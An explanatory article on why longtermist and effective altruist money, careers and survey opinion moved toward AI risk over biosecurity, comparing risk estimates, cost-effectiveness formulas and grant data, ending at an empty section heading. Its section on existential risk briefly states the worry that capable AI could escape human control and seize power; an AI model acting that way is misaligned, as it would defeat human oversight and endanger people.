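# Why AI Overtook Biosecurity in Longtermist Priorities After 2020

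## Longtermism, biosecurity and how causes are compared

Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Its adherents hold that people born centuries from now matter as much as people alive today, that there could be vastly more of them, and that present choices can affect how their lives go. Most of its supporters and funding come from effective altruism (EA) or circles close to it. EA is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. EA donors also fund malaria nets and campaigns against factory farming, and many EA members are not longtermists.

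Before 2020, longtermists treated advanced AI and engineered pandemics as the leading threats to humanity's future. Over the following years, longtermist money and careers moved towards AI much faster than towards biosecurity, even though COVID-19 had killed millions of people. Biosecurity here means work to prevent or withstand pandemics, above all deliberate or engineered ones. What longtermists feared to begin with, and how they compare causes, may partly explain the difference.

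### Existential risk and the worst pandemics

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, defined an existential risk as one that threatens humanity with early extinction or with the permanent and drastic loss of its potential. He borrowed the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the difference between peace and the 99% war is greater than the difference between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because extinction also prevents all the history that would otherwise have followed.

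Bostrom made a rough estimate that if a billion people can live on Earth at any one time for another billion years, at least 10<sup>16</sup> lives of normal length lie ahead. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then be worth at least 100 million lives in expectation. This calculation depends on the assumptions that the value of lives adds up, and that it makes no difference when a life occurs or whether the person exists yet. Many philosophers reject at least one of these assumptions. But for anyone who accepts them, a disaster that kills tens of millions and does not destroy civilisation can matter less than a small chance of one that kills everyone.

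Natural pandemics rank low by this standard, terrible as they have been. Humans have lived with infectious disease for some 300,000 years. According to *Improving biosecurity and pandemic preparedness*, a guide from Giving What We Can, an EA organisation that promotes charitable giving, our species would have had less than a one in four chance of surviving this long if disease had carried more than a 0.05% risk of extinction per century. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) also noted in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* that a pathogen's deadliness often trades off against its ability to spread, so evolution may push against the worst combinations. Disease has wiped out only one mammal species on record, a rat on Christmas Island. Humanity's long survival is weaker evidence about present risk than about past risk because air travel, dense cities and huge herds of livestock are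 new, though so are vaccines and modern sanitation.

Someone who designs a pathogen does not face evolution's constraints. Untreated rabies kills nearly everyone who develops it, and the 1918 flu reached almost every human community. No known disease combines the worst of such traits, but Millett and Snyder-Beattie argued that advances in biotechnology might let people create one that does. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose risk estimates longtermists often cite, also estimates a far higher risk from engineered pandemics than from natural ones.

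An informal survey at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks brings out how the worry shifts as the disaster grows. These were the median answers:

| Outcome by 2100 | Natural pandemic | Engineered pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 million deaths | 60% | 30% |
| At least 1 billion deaths | 5% | 10% |
| Human extinction | 0.05% | 2% |

The participants thought a natural pandemic was twice as likely as an engineered one to kill a million people, but only one-fortieth as likely to kill everyone. These were guesses by people who had chosen to attend a conference on catastrophe. Millett and Snyder-Beattie instead extrapolated from the death tolls of past attacks, and estimated the risk of extinction from bioterrorism at about 0.00014% a year, or 0.014% a century. They considered that figure conservative, since past attacks are a poor guide to what future technology will allow.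 In a later forecasting tournament, median estimates of the risk of extinction from biological causes by 2100 ranged from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 100, a 500-fold range, according to *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers that do a lot of good. The tournament had picked its experts from people already working on catastrophic risks.

In *Center for Health Security publishes first working definition of Global Catastrophic Biological Risks* (2017), the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security defined a global catastrophic biological risk (GCBR) as an event in which biological agents could cause a sudden, extraordinary disaster too widespread for governments and the private sector together to control. The agents may emerge naturally, escape from a laboratory, or be released deliberately. Under this definition, a GCBR need not threaten extinction,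 so the term covers more than existential risks. Some longtermists use it more narrowly. Giving What We Can, for example, reserves it for events that endanger humanity's survival or long-term potential.

COVID-19 has caused about seven million recorded deaths, and the true toll is probably much higher. Even so, it falls well short of the 100 million deaths that Millett and Snyder-Beattie used as a loose threshold for a global catastrophe. The pandemic exposed weak defences, but it was much smaller than the events longtermists had in mind when they put pandemics near the top of their priorities.

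Fears about AI have less historical precedent than fears about pandemics. Longtermists worry that highly capable AI systems could escape human control and seize power, or that people could use them to do great harm. Much of the argument concerns transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. 80,000 Hours considers an existential catastrophe from AI more likely than a biological one, but grants that the case for AI risk is more speculative because past pandemics have shown that they can kill on a large scale.

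### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

A larger risk is not automatically a better use of money. To compare causes, effective altruists usually ask how important a problem is, how tractable, and how neglected. Holden Karnofsky developed this approach around 2013 at what later became Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, and Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, turned it into a formula in 2014, according to the EA Forum's entry on the *ITN framework*. The version in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* multiplies three terms:

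good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The first bracket is importance, or how much better the world would be if people solved the problem or a given part of it. The second is tractability, the share of the problem that a given percentage increase in effort would solve. The third is neglectedness, which depends only on how much others already spend. An extra $1 million raises a $10 million budget by 10% and a $1 billion budget by 0.1%. Multiplying the three brackets cancels the percentages and gives the good done per extra dollar. The unit can also be a year of someone's work instead of a dollar.

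The formula therefore ranks causes by how much good the next dollar or career would do, not by how bad the problems are, and it does not show whether past spending was wise.

How quickly the value of extra money falls depends on the shape of the returns. Cotton-Barratt argued that the expected benefits of work on a problem of unknown difficulty should often grow roughly with the logarithm of the resources:

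benefit = k × log(resources) + a constant

If returns are logarithmic, each doubling of resources produces the same amount of progress, and the value of one more dollar is proportional to k divided by current spending. Coefficient Giving has treated returns to its grantmaking as logarithmic "by default", according to the EA Forum post *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility*.

In a hypothetical example, problem A carries a 10% risk of existential catastrophe and already receives $200 million a year, while problem B carries a 1% risk and receives $10 million. Doubling either budget would remove one hundredth of that problem's risk. This would reduce A's risk by 0.1 percentage points for $200 million and B's by 0.01 points for $10 million. With logarithmic returns, an extra $1 million would reduce the risk from A by about 7 in a million and the risk from B by about 14 in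 a million. The extra money would do nearly twice as much good if it went to B, because A is ten times as risky but already has twenty times the funding.

A should still have the larger budget. Once spending on B reaches $20 million, an extra dollar does as much good in A as in B. If one donor could divide the whole $210 million afresh, the best split would give A about $191 million and B about $19 million. A donor who thinks AI deserves most of the money can therefore consistently give the next grant to biosecurity, or the reverse, depending on how much each cause already has.

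The answer also depends on how quickly returns diminish. The same *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility* mentions that in 2021 Coefficient Giving modelled returns at GiveWell, a charity evaluator that works mainly on global health, as falling more slowly than logarithmic returns, with an exponent of 0.375 instead of 1. If that exponent applies to both invented problems, and the benefits from A are still ten times as large at any given budget, then having twenty times the money cuts the value of A's next dollar by a factor of only about three, so A comfortably beats B. Another EA Forum post, *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact*, questions whether charitable work faces diminishing returns as reliably as business does. If returns sometimes increase, the case for seeking out neglected causes weakens further.

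The comparison also depends on what is counted. 80,000 Hours warns that a narrowly defined problem tends to score better than a broad one, and biosecurity has no agreed boundary. Governments spend billions on biodefence and public health, but only some of that money does much against the worst pandemics. Counting all of it makes biosecurity look crowded next to AI safety, but much of the difference disappears if only work aimed at GCBRs is included. 80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort and allows for indirect work when assessing tractability, reasoning that such work will already have used up some of the promising approaches.

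These estimates involve so much guesswork that small differences between them mean little. 80,000 Hours scores problems on a scale where two points stand for a factor of ten, and is reasonably confident in a ranking only when the gap reaches four points, a factor of a hundred. B's twofold advantage over A is only 0.6 of a point. AI and biosecurity may well be too close to rank confidently by that standard, since 80,000 Hours considers catastrophic pandemics "somewhat less pressing" than AI, and probably not massively so. Personal fit can decide the choice for an individual, since a trained biologist may do more good in biosecurity even if AI ranks higher in general.

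### Four meanings of "priority"

The claim that longtermists came to prioritise AI could refer to its rank on a published list, its share of money or people, or opinion in surveys. Evidence about one of these is fairly weak evidence about the others.

The best-known published list is the ranking of pressing problems that 80,000 Hours keeps for people choosing a career. A problem's rank is advice about where one more person should work, and it doesn't show how many people already work on that problem.

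Funding depends on far fewer decisions. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest longtermist funder. Most of the money it gives away comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving (2025) reports that it has helped the couple give over $4 billion across all causes. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is a grantmaking process for work on existential risk, funded mainly by Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype. The Long-Term Future Fund pools donations, many from individuals, and makes mostly smaller grants. The FTX Future Fund launched in February 2022 with wealth from the crypto exchange FTX and ended when the exchange collapsed that November.

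A cause's share of people is the proportion of the community that works on it or is training to. The main source on opinion is the EA Survey, in which the research organisation Rethink Priorities asks members how much the community should prioritise each cause. There are also smaller polls from meetings of EA leaders.

Just before the pandemic, AI and biosecurity received similar funding within effective altruism (EA), but AI had more people working on it. 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* estimates that in 2019 AI received $40 million and biosecurity $41 million, each about 10% of EA funding. Among the most engaged members, 18% of the work went to AI and 4% to biosecurity. Leaders polled at a 2020 meeting, where staff of longtermist organisations were heavily represented, wanted 28% of all resources to go to AI and 9% to biosecurity. 80,000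 Hours describes its own figures as extremely rough, but a gap of more than four to one in people is hard to explain by rounding.

The measures can also change at different speeds. Coefficient Giving often commits money for three years or more, so a single large grant can distort the figures for one year. The 2019 estimates therefore average its grants over three years. Coefficient Giving supplied well over half of the EA funding in those estimates, and a decision by its small staff could shift the money before most people in EA had changed their minds. Careers take longer to redirect, particularly when the work requires a doctorate in biology. A survey that asks people to rate causes one by one can record rising support for both AI and biosecurity, but shares of a budget must add up to 100%, so biosecurity's share can fall even when it receives more money than the year before.

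## How AI and biosecurity ranked before 2020

When COVID-19 arrived, AI already led biosecurity in published rankings, in the number of people working on it, and in what community leaders said they wanted, sometimes by a wide margin. The two were level in funding, so the word "overtook" is accurate only for funding.

### Rankings and risk estimates

80,000 Hours has ranked risks from AI as its top problem since 2016, according to its *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems*. Its article on AI risk mostly concerned the danger that powerful AI might develop goals at odds with human interests. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019* noted that the list at that time highlighted AI and biosecurity at the top, and also included nuclear security and climate change. The ranking doesn't show how far AI was ahead of biosecurity.

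Also in 2016, the largest funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), raised AI risk to near the top of its priorities, Inside Philanthropy reported in *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. Open Philanthropy also gave $5.5 million to help launch the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley, its largest grant to the field until then. Events after 2020 therefore can't explain why AI ranked so high on these lists.

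Toby Ord ranked the two risks in the same order in *The Precipice* (2020), which he wrote before COVID-19. He estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about 1 in 10 from unaligned AI and 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics. Both estimates cover existential catastrophes in Bostrom's sense, not only extinction. The AI estimate covers systems whose goals conflict with human interests, but not people using obedient AI to do harm. The pandemic estimate excludes natural pandemics and any engineered outbreak from which civilisation would recover, however many people it killed.

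Both figures are Ord's own judgement. His 1 in 30 is more than 200 times the 0.014% a century that Millett and Snyder-Beattie extrapolated from past attacks, although their figure covers only extinction through bioterrorism. Someone could accept Ord's estimate for AI and still think his estimate of biological risk was much too high, or the reverse.

### Why funding was level

The evidence that AI and biosecurity received similar funding is 80,000 Hours' estimate of about $40 million for each in 2019, out of a $416 million total. Benjamin Todd, who made the estimate, averaged Open Philanthropy's grants to each cause from 2017 to 2019, using its database and making minor adjustments, which gave about $260 million a year across all causes. For other donors to longtermist causes and to building the EA movement, he roughly added up donations from the medium-sized donors he knew about, rounded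 the total up to $30 million a year, and divided it among causes according to his impressions.

Todd had not checked the figures with the people involved, and he called the $30 million especially uncertain. He also counted only donors who give explicitly in the name of effective altruism, which excludes billions of dollars that others spend on global health, climate change and pandemic prevention. His totals are therefore useful for comparing what the community chose to fund, but they are a poor guide to how neglected either problem was worldwide.

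*Historical EA funding data*, a later tally of public grant records, reaches a different total for 2019. It excludes Open Philanthropy grants in fields such as criminal justice reform and includes no guesses about undocumented donors. Excluding criminal justice raises the percentages for both AI and biosecurity. Omitting the guesses matters more here, because Todd relied on his impressions to estimate how much of the $30 million went to each.

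The more serious weakness is that two grants dominate the AI figure. Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $30 million over three years for OpenAI, then a non-profit research lab. In January 2019 it recommended $55 million over five years for a new policy research centre at Georgetown University, according to its *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. Both grants fall inside Todd's three-year window. If he counted each in full when it was awarded, they make up about $28 million of his $40 million a year. If the Georgetown grant had come a year later, the AI average would have been about $22 million, and biosecurity would have seemed to receive nearly twice as much.

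Inside Philanthropy's *Important But Neglected* put Open Philanthropy's total giving on AI at just over $110 million by March 2019, so the Georgetown grant alone made up about half. The centre also studies other emerging technologies, so counting the whole grant as AI funding probably overstates AI's share a little. Open Philanthropy also made large biosecurity grants. In September 2019 it recommended $19.5 million over three years for the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (Good Ventures, *CHS — Biosecurity, Global Health Security, Global Catastrophic Risks (2019)*). Because the grants were so large and irregular, AI and biosecurity funding were level only to within a factor of about two. In December 2020, an EA Forum commenter compared Open Philanthropy's totals and found that it had spent about $1.50 on AI for every dollar on biosecurity.

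Even at that ratio, biosecurity did far better from Open Philanthropy than from smaller donors. Open Philanthropy treated AI and biosecurity as the two topics of its programme on global catastrophic risks, and funded both. The Long-Term Future Fund also publicly described the two as its special concerns, but the same commenter classified its grants and found five for pandemics, worth $114,000 in all. AI had received about 19 times as much, more than half of the fund's grant money. Forecasting projects had received two and a half times as much as pandemics, and rationality training more than four times as much.

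The fund's managers answered that they received few applications for pandemic work. Two said they were roughly as keen on an additional biosecurity project as on an additional AI safety one. The commenter replied that waiting for applications was a poor way to find biosecurity projects, since few people in EA worked on the subject and organisations like the Johns Hopkins centre were unlikely to apply. If the fund managers are right, the 19-to-1 ratio mostly reflects how many people were working on each problem, and is weaker evidence of what grantmakers thought of the two problems.

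Individual donors gave little to biosecurity either. In donations reported to Giving What We Can, the Johns Hopkins centre ranked 58th among recipients, with $257,000 from 17 donors. Dedicated biosecurity organisations received less than half a percent of the money given to the top 100 recipients, and that includes some gifts made after 2020.

These smaller donors barely affected the totals. Nineteen times $114,000 is about $2.2 million over the whole life of the Long-Term Future Fund, compared with $40 million a year. Funding was level because one large funder spread its grants.

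### Where people worked and what they wanted

Todd's shares for the most engaged members, 18% working on AI and 4% on biosecurity, come from the 2019 EA Survey. Respondents could name several problems they were working on, so he rescaled the answers to add up to 100%. The most engaged members rated themselves 5 out of 5, a level meant for people who might help lead an EA group or work at an EA organisation. Todd applied these shares to his estimate of the community's size, and valued a year of work at $100,000 so that he could add labour to money.

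| 80,000 Hours' figures | AI | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Funding in 2019 | $40 million | $41 million |
| Highly engaged people | 430 | 96 |
| Funding plus value of labour | $83 million | $51 million |
| Share of all EA resources | 13% | 8% |
| Share leaders wanted, 2020 poll | 28% | 9% |

The headcounts are less reliable than the ratio between them, because Todd later corrected a mistake about which levels of engagement his total covered. He also guessed the price of labour, and thought his guess could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

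The last two rows show that leaders wanted AI's share to more than double, while biosecurity already had about the share they thought it should have. Todd reports very similar answers from a broader leaders' meeting in 2019, so the pandemic cannot have created this preference. If funders had moved towards the shares leaders wanted after 2019, the gap between AI and biosecurity would have widened without anyone changing their mind about either.

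Ordinary members rated the two causes more evenly. In the 2018 survey, Rethink Priorities asked people to rate each cause from 1 (it should get no resources) to 5 (it should be the top priority), and 2,455 people rated at least one. AI and biosecurity each had a median of 3 ("significant resources") and an average between 3 and 4 (a near-top priority). In 2019, 2,033 people gave ratings. Global poverty and cause prioritisation had the two highest averages, followed in order by AI, climate change and biosecurity. At least 44% of respondents rated AI a top or near-top priority, and at least 44% rated biosecurity that highly.

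The gap was much wider in first choices. Only 4% of respondents made biosecurity a top priority in 2018, and the same share did in 2019, according to Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*. In 2018, 22.6% of men and 9.3% of women made AI a top priority, so even women chose AI more than twice as often as the whole sample chose biosecurity.

Many people thought biosecurity should be near the top, but very few thought it should be first. This may help explain why the two causes had similar budgets but such different numbers of staff. A foundation can fund its second priority generously, but most people have one career at a time, so someone who thinks biosecurity is nearly as important as AI may still work on AI. This explanation is conjecture, since the surveys did not test it, but it fits the figures.

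Biosecurity's strongest supporters were also less attached to longtermism than AI's. In a 2019 Rethink Priorities survey, respondents had to choose between broad causes such as global poverty, animal welfare and the long-term future. Among those who had rated AI a top priority, 85% chose the long-term future, compared with 55% of those who had rated biosecurity a top priority. Many of the other biosecurity supporters may have valued pandemic work mainly because it would protect people in the near term.

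AI's average rating had risen since 2015, but different people answered each year, so newcomers could have produced the rise without anybody changing their mind. Some members did change their minds, since 42% of those asked in 2019 said they now prioritised a different cause from the one they had favoured on joining. Most of those who named their old cause had started with global poverty. Among people who had left global poverty, AI was the most common new top priority, though well short of a majority. AI's gains before the pandemic therefore came largely from global poverty, and biosecurity doesn't seem to have lost much support to AI.

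More involved members rated AI higher. Members of LessWrong, an online forum long interested in AI risk, had about 2.5 times the odds of giving AI top priority, after controlling for other differences that Rethink Priorities measured. However, its models explained only 2–11% of the variation in ratings.

### Was biosecurity short of people?

AI's lead in staff struck some people as too large. When Young (2021), in *What high-level change would you make to EA strategy?*, asked readers of the EA Forum for their ideas, one passed on a remark he had heard at a conference, that effective altruists were "flocking too much towards anything AI". Simon Grimm, who disclosed that he worked in biosecurity, agreed. Citing Todd and Ord, he pointed out that AI had 4.5 times as many engaged people as biosecurity but was only three times as great a risk. He was moderately confident that more people should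 move into biosecurity, especially while the pandemic had made progress on preparedness easier. (Grimm described Ord's figures as risks of extinction, which is narrower than what Ord estimated, but the ratio is the same.)

If returns to extra people are logarithmic and the two problems are equally tractable, one more person would do about one and a half times as much good in biosecurity as in AI. That difference is about a third of a point on 80,000 Hours' scale, far too small for a confident ranking. It also depends heavily on Ord's risk estimates. If the risk from AI stays at 1 in 10, AI ranks higher once the risk from engineered pandemics falls below about 1 in 45. But forecasters who put biological risk that low might well put AI risk lower too, and the ranking depends on the ratio of the two risks.

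Grimm's comparison also leaves out money. With equal funding for the two causes, Ord's numbers make the next dollar three times as valuable in AI. Adding labour and money together at Todd's prices, AI had about 1.6 times biosecurity's resources for three times the risk, so AI was under-resourced relative to its risk. To reverse that result, a year of an engaged person's work would have to be worth nearly $600,000, which is within Todd's factor-of-ten range but far from his best guess.

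A well-funded field may still struggle to find people to hire. Todd described biosecurity as having a lot of funding relative to people, and AI as having a balance of the two. By his figures and Ord's, a new recruit in 2019 had some reason to choose biosecurity, but a funder with equal budgets for both fields had a stronger reason to spend its next dollar on AI.

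## How money, jobs and opinion moved from 2020 to 2026

In 2024, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI and $30 million to biosecurity, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). AI received 5.6 times as much as biosecurity, compared with 1 to 1.5 times as much around 2019 and 2020. The ratio hardly changed in 2025, when Coefficient Giving roughly doubled both budgets.

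Opinion within EA changed less than funding did, and at different times. Members' ratings of biosecurity rose from 2020 to 2022 and then fell slightly, while their ratings of AI kept rising. The evidence on jobs is weaker than the evidence on money or opinion, because nobody has counted biosecurity staff the same way from year to year.

| Year | Coefficient Giving: AI | Coefficient Giving: biosecurity | SFF: AI / biosecurity | EA Survey | People in the field |
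|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Uneven growth | About level | – | 6% make biosecurity the top priority | – |
| 2022 | Technical grants peak | About level | – | Biosecurity's average rating peaks | AI: about 400 |
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million | $15.0 million / $0.6 million | Top priority: AI 35%, biosecurity 15% | – |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million | $29.4 million / $2.6 million | – | AI: about 1,100 |
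| 2026 | Over $1 billion expected for the year | Over $150 million by early September | – | – | Biosecurity: about 160 |

### Biosecurity's ratings peaked in 2022

Support for biosecurity rose only modestly in the first EA Survey after COVID-19 arrived. In 2020, Rethink Priorities found that 6% of respondents made it their top priority, up from 4% in each of the two previous surveys. Global poverty had the highest average rating, followed by AI and research into which causes to prioritise, which were rated about the same. Biosecurity was in the next group, alongside climate change and building the EA movement.

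The next survey showed a larger rise. It ran in November and December 2022 and drew about 3,000 ratings for each cause. In *EA Survey: Cause Prioritization*, Elsey and Moss reported that ratings of biosecurity and nuclear security had both risen sharply since 2020. They suggested that the pandemic and the war in Ukraine might have made these risks more visible, but they could not be sure because ratings of several other causes had also risen.

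Elsey and Moss compared two causes by giving each respondent a score of 1 for rating the first cause higher, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for rating it lower, then averaging the scores. AI, biosecurity and global poverty all averaged close to 0.5 against one another, so at the end of 2022 a member was about as likely to rate biosecurity above AI as below it. Half of the respondents called biosecurity a near-top priority, but far fewer put it first than put AI first.

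By 2024, a gap had opened between support for the two causes. Of the roughly 1,850 people who answered that year's survey, 35% called AI the top priority and 15% chose biosecurity. The gap is much smaller when near-top ratings are included. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* puts those totals at about 70% for AI and 62% for biosecurity, because 47% of respondents rated biosecurity just below the top.

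The average ratings were also fairly close. On the survey's five-point scale, AI averaged just under 4. Biosecurity could have averaged at most about 3.8, since 38% of respondents gave it a 3 or less.

Average support for biosecurity rose between the 2020 and 2022 surveys, reached its highest level in any survey in 2022, and fell by 2024. Ballan describes support for most causes as peaking around 2020, but that date is wrong for biosecurity. Rethink Priorities lists the war in Ukraine among the likely reasons for the "2020" peak, but Russia's full-scale invasion only began in February 2022, so the label may be a mistake.

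However, the share of members who put biosecurity first was two and a half times as large in 2024 as in 2020, even after its average fell. Part of the change in support for both causes could come from a change in who answered the survey. Highly engaged members, who tend to favour AI, made up 44% of respondents in 2019 and 55% in 2022. But support for AI and biosecurity also rose among less engaged members over those years, so the changing mix of respondents cannot explain the whole change.

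Ratings are also a poor guide to how members would divide a budget. In a smaller survey of about 600 people from December 2023 to January 2024, Rethink Priorities asked for percentages instead. On average, respondents gave 23.2% of resources to AI and 16.0% to all other existential risks together. This would match Coefficient Giving's 5.6 to 1 ratio of AI to biosecurity only if respondents meant about a quarter of that 16% for biosecurity. That seems low, since members rated biosecurity highest among the other existential risks. Funding had probably moved further towards AI than the average member wanted.

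### Funding before 2024

AI safety funding was growing before the pandemic. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* cites a Centre for Effective Altruism estimate that global spending on AI safety was about $9 million in 2017. Later estimates are higher partly because they define the field more broadly.

Open Philanthropy's funding for AI also rose, but unevenly. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants* fitted a straight line to the annual totals from 2015 to 2021 and found an average increase of about $9.3 million a year, after adjusting for inflation. The correlation between year and amount was 0.65, so the line accounts for only 42% of the variation. With just seven annual totals, a correlation that strong would appear about one time in nine if there were no trend. The typical grant did not clearly grow over the period.

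After a reader of *Historical EA funding data* asked whether AI had squeezed out other longtermist causes, the compiler broke down Open Philanthropy's grants by topic. AI funding had gone up, while the other longtermist areas had received about the same as over the previous five years or so. On this reading, biosecurity did not lose money to AI, and the extra AI money was either new or came from causes outside longtermism, such as global health.

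Another reader found this hard to reconcile with cutbacks at organisations that work on global catastrophes. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which studies how to feed people after a catastrophe, had cut back heavily, and two research centres had also shrunk. The compiler replied that the breakdown covered only Open Philanthropy, not SFF or the Long-Term Future Fund. One donor's funding can stay level while funding elsewhere falls, and "other longtermist areas" covers more than biosecurity.

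80,000 Hours estimated that in 2019 EA donors were giving $41 million a year to biosecurity and $40 million to AI. In 2024, Coefficient Giving alone gave $30 million to biosecurity and $168 million to AI. The biosecurity figure is somewhat lower, and lower still in real terms because US prices rose by more than a fifth. The AI figure is about four times as large, and the true multiple is probably larger, since the 2019 estimate covers every EA donor and includes the big Georgetown policy grant.

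AI funding also grew unevenly. In the public records, Open Philanthropy's grants for technical AI safety peaked in 2022 and then declined. The Future Fund made grants only in 2022, which makes that year even more unusual. Someone looking only at published technical grants in 2024 could reasonably have concluded that money was leaving AI safety.

That conclusion would have been mistaken because the records were incomplete. They included only about $28 million of technical AI safety grants for 2024, one-sixth of the $168 million that Coefficient Giving reports for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people for the field). Some of the gap arises because the two figures cover different categories, but Coefficient Giving also publishes some grants late and others never. One reader of *Historical EA funding data* estimated that the public database might be missing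 as much as half of Coefficient Giving's 2025 spending on catastrophic risks.

The missing grants can change the apparent trend. *Historical EA funding data* at first showed a steady decline in EA funding after 2022, but its compiler withdrew that conclusion after adding Coefficient Giving's unpublished grants and money from Longview Philanthropy and Founders Pledge. *EA Grants Database* (Foerster, 2026) introduced a website that gathers the same kind of data automatically. Soon after the launch, a reader noticed that the site had no Coefficient Giving grants later than September, and Foerster fixed the fault. The site still covers only funders who publish their grants or totals, and it cannot list grants that a funder never publishes.

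Some grants are also hard to assign to one cause because they carry labels for both. Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness"* includes $2.17 million for Global Shield, a group that lobbies governments about catastrophic risks in general, but the entry itself is labelled "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". A researcher can count the same money towards either cause. The records for 2020 to 2023 are therefore good enough to show AI pulling ahead, but not to say by exactly how much in any one year.

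### Funding since 2024

Coefficient Giving's biosecurity budget, which had been flat until 2024, rose from $30 million that year to $65 million in 2025. Its AI budget grew slightly more slowly, from $168 million to $351 million, so the ratio of AI to biosecurity funding fell from 5.6 to 5.4. The gap in dollars still doubled, from $138 million to $286 million, because AI started from a much higher base.

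The 2026 figures for AI and biosecurity cover different periods, so they can't be compared directly. Coefficient Giving expected to commit over $1 billion to AI in the whole year, but its biosecurity figure of more than $150 million runs only to early September. Dividing the first by the second gives 6.7, which overstates the gap. If biosecurity grants continued at the same monthly rate, they would reach about $225 million for the year, and the ratio would be about 4.4. Neither ratio is very reliable, because large grants arrive irregularly. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI, slightly more than in all of 2025.

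Some of these commitments will also pay for work in later years. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, will receive $68 million over three years. The largest AI safety grant, $160 million for a new alignment research organisation called Resolution, is about as much as all of biosecurity had received in 2026 by the time of the announcement.

Coefficient Giving says its AI totals cover technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding. It does not mention AI policy, which has a separate team, so the totals probably leave out policy grants. If so, the funding gap between AI and biosecurity is wider than the ratios indicate.

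SFF favours AI even more heavily. Its 2025 round recommended about $34.2 million for 89 organisations, of which roughly $29.4 million (86%) was for AI and $2.6 million (7.5%) for biosecurity, a ratio of more than 11 to 1. Some of the organisations work on more than one problem, so these shares are the midpoints of possible ranges, which are 82% to 89% for AI and about 7% to 8% for biosecurity.

In 2024, SFF distributed $21.1 million, with about 71% going to AI and 2.8% to biosecurity. The biosecurity figure counts just four organisations and leaves out the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on AI, biosecurity and general policy. It received $1.08 million, nearly twice as much as those four combined. Counting its whole grant as biosecurity would raise the 2024 share to about 8% and eliminate the following year's apparent increase, in which biosecurity's share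 more than doubled. AI's apparent gain is also uncertain, because about 13% of the 2024 money has no category.

Until 2024 AI funding multiplied while biosecurity funding stayed level or shrank. Since then both have grown very fast. Coefficient Giving is also giving much more in 2026 to global health and farm animal welfare, which are outside longtermism. This is partly because it expects many new donors and wants organisations to be ready for them.

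### How many people work on each

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time staff worked on AI safety in 2025, up from 400 in 2022. The number of technical researchers doubled from 300 to 600, while staff in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work rose from 100 to 500. The number of technical staff had grown slowly until about 2020, and growth in non-technical work sped up around 2023.

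The method was to list organisations, look at their websites and estimate how many of their staff worked on AI safety. Several readers criticised it. One pointed out that the count misses academics who work on AI safety outside organisations that call themselves AI safety groups. A researcher at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence said that perhaps a quarter of the 25 people counted there did relevant work. The list also includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40.

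Some of the growth since 2022 probably comes from a more thorough search. The newer list implies that technical staff grew by about 21% a year, or 77% over three years, rather than doubling. Not everyone on the list is a longtermist, and about 135 of the 1,100 work for government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the European AI Office. The count measures the size of the field, not how many people in EA chose AI.

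Biosecurity has only one comparable figure. In *10 big projects for reducing bio x-risk*, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving counted about 160 people worldwide who work full-time on reducing existential risk from biology. An earlier estimate from the same team was below 100. The field may have grown, or the later count may just have been more careful.

The counts of 1,100 people in AI safety and 160 in biosecurity give a ratio of about 7 to 1, compared with 4.5 to 1 among highly engaged EA members in 2019. The gap may have widened, but these counts don't show much about how far, because the biosecurity count is much stricter. It leaves out people who work on ordinary pandemics, while the AI count includes staff who study problems well short of extinction. The two counts also come from different years. They do show that AI safety is several times larger than biosecurity, as it already was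 in 2019.

*A call for biosecurity fieldbuilding*, by staff at Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, argues that biosecurity is now probably neglected relative to AI safety at the margin, meaning for the next person or dollar. In 2026, Coefficient Giving also invited new biosecurity proposals, initially of no more than 500 words.

Ajeya Cotra, known for her work on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, went further in *Ajeya's quick takes* (2025), suggesting that a number of generalists should leave AI safety and policy for biosecurity. She still put the existential risk from AI at about 20–30% and from biology at only 1–3%. At the midpoints of those ranges, AI is about 12 times as risky, and perhaps seven times as many people work on it. If returns are logarithmic and the two fields are equally tractable, the next person would therefore do more good in AI. Her case depends on biosecurity being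 more tractable. She thinks it has plenty of fairly straightforward work that could greatly reduce the risk, and that such work is harder to find in AI.

Her advice suggests that at least some of the people who helped build AI's lead in staff no longer saw that lead as a sign of where extra effort was most useful.

### Three tests for an explanation

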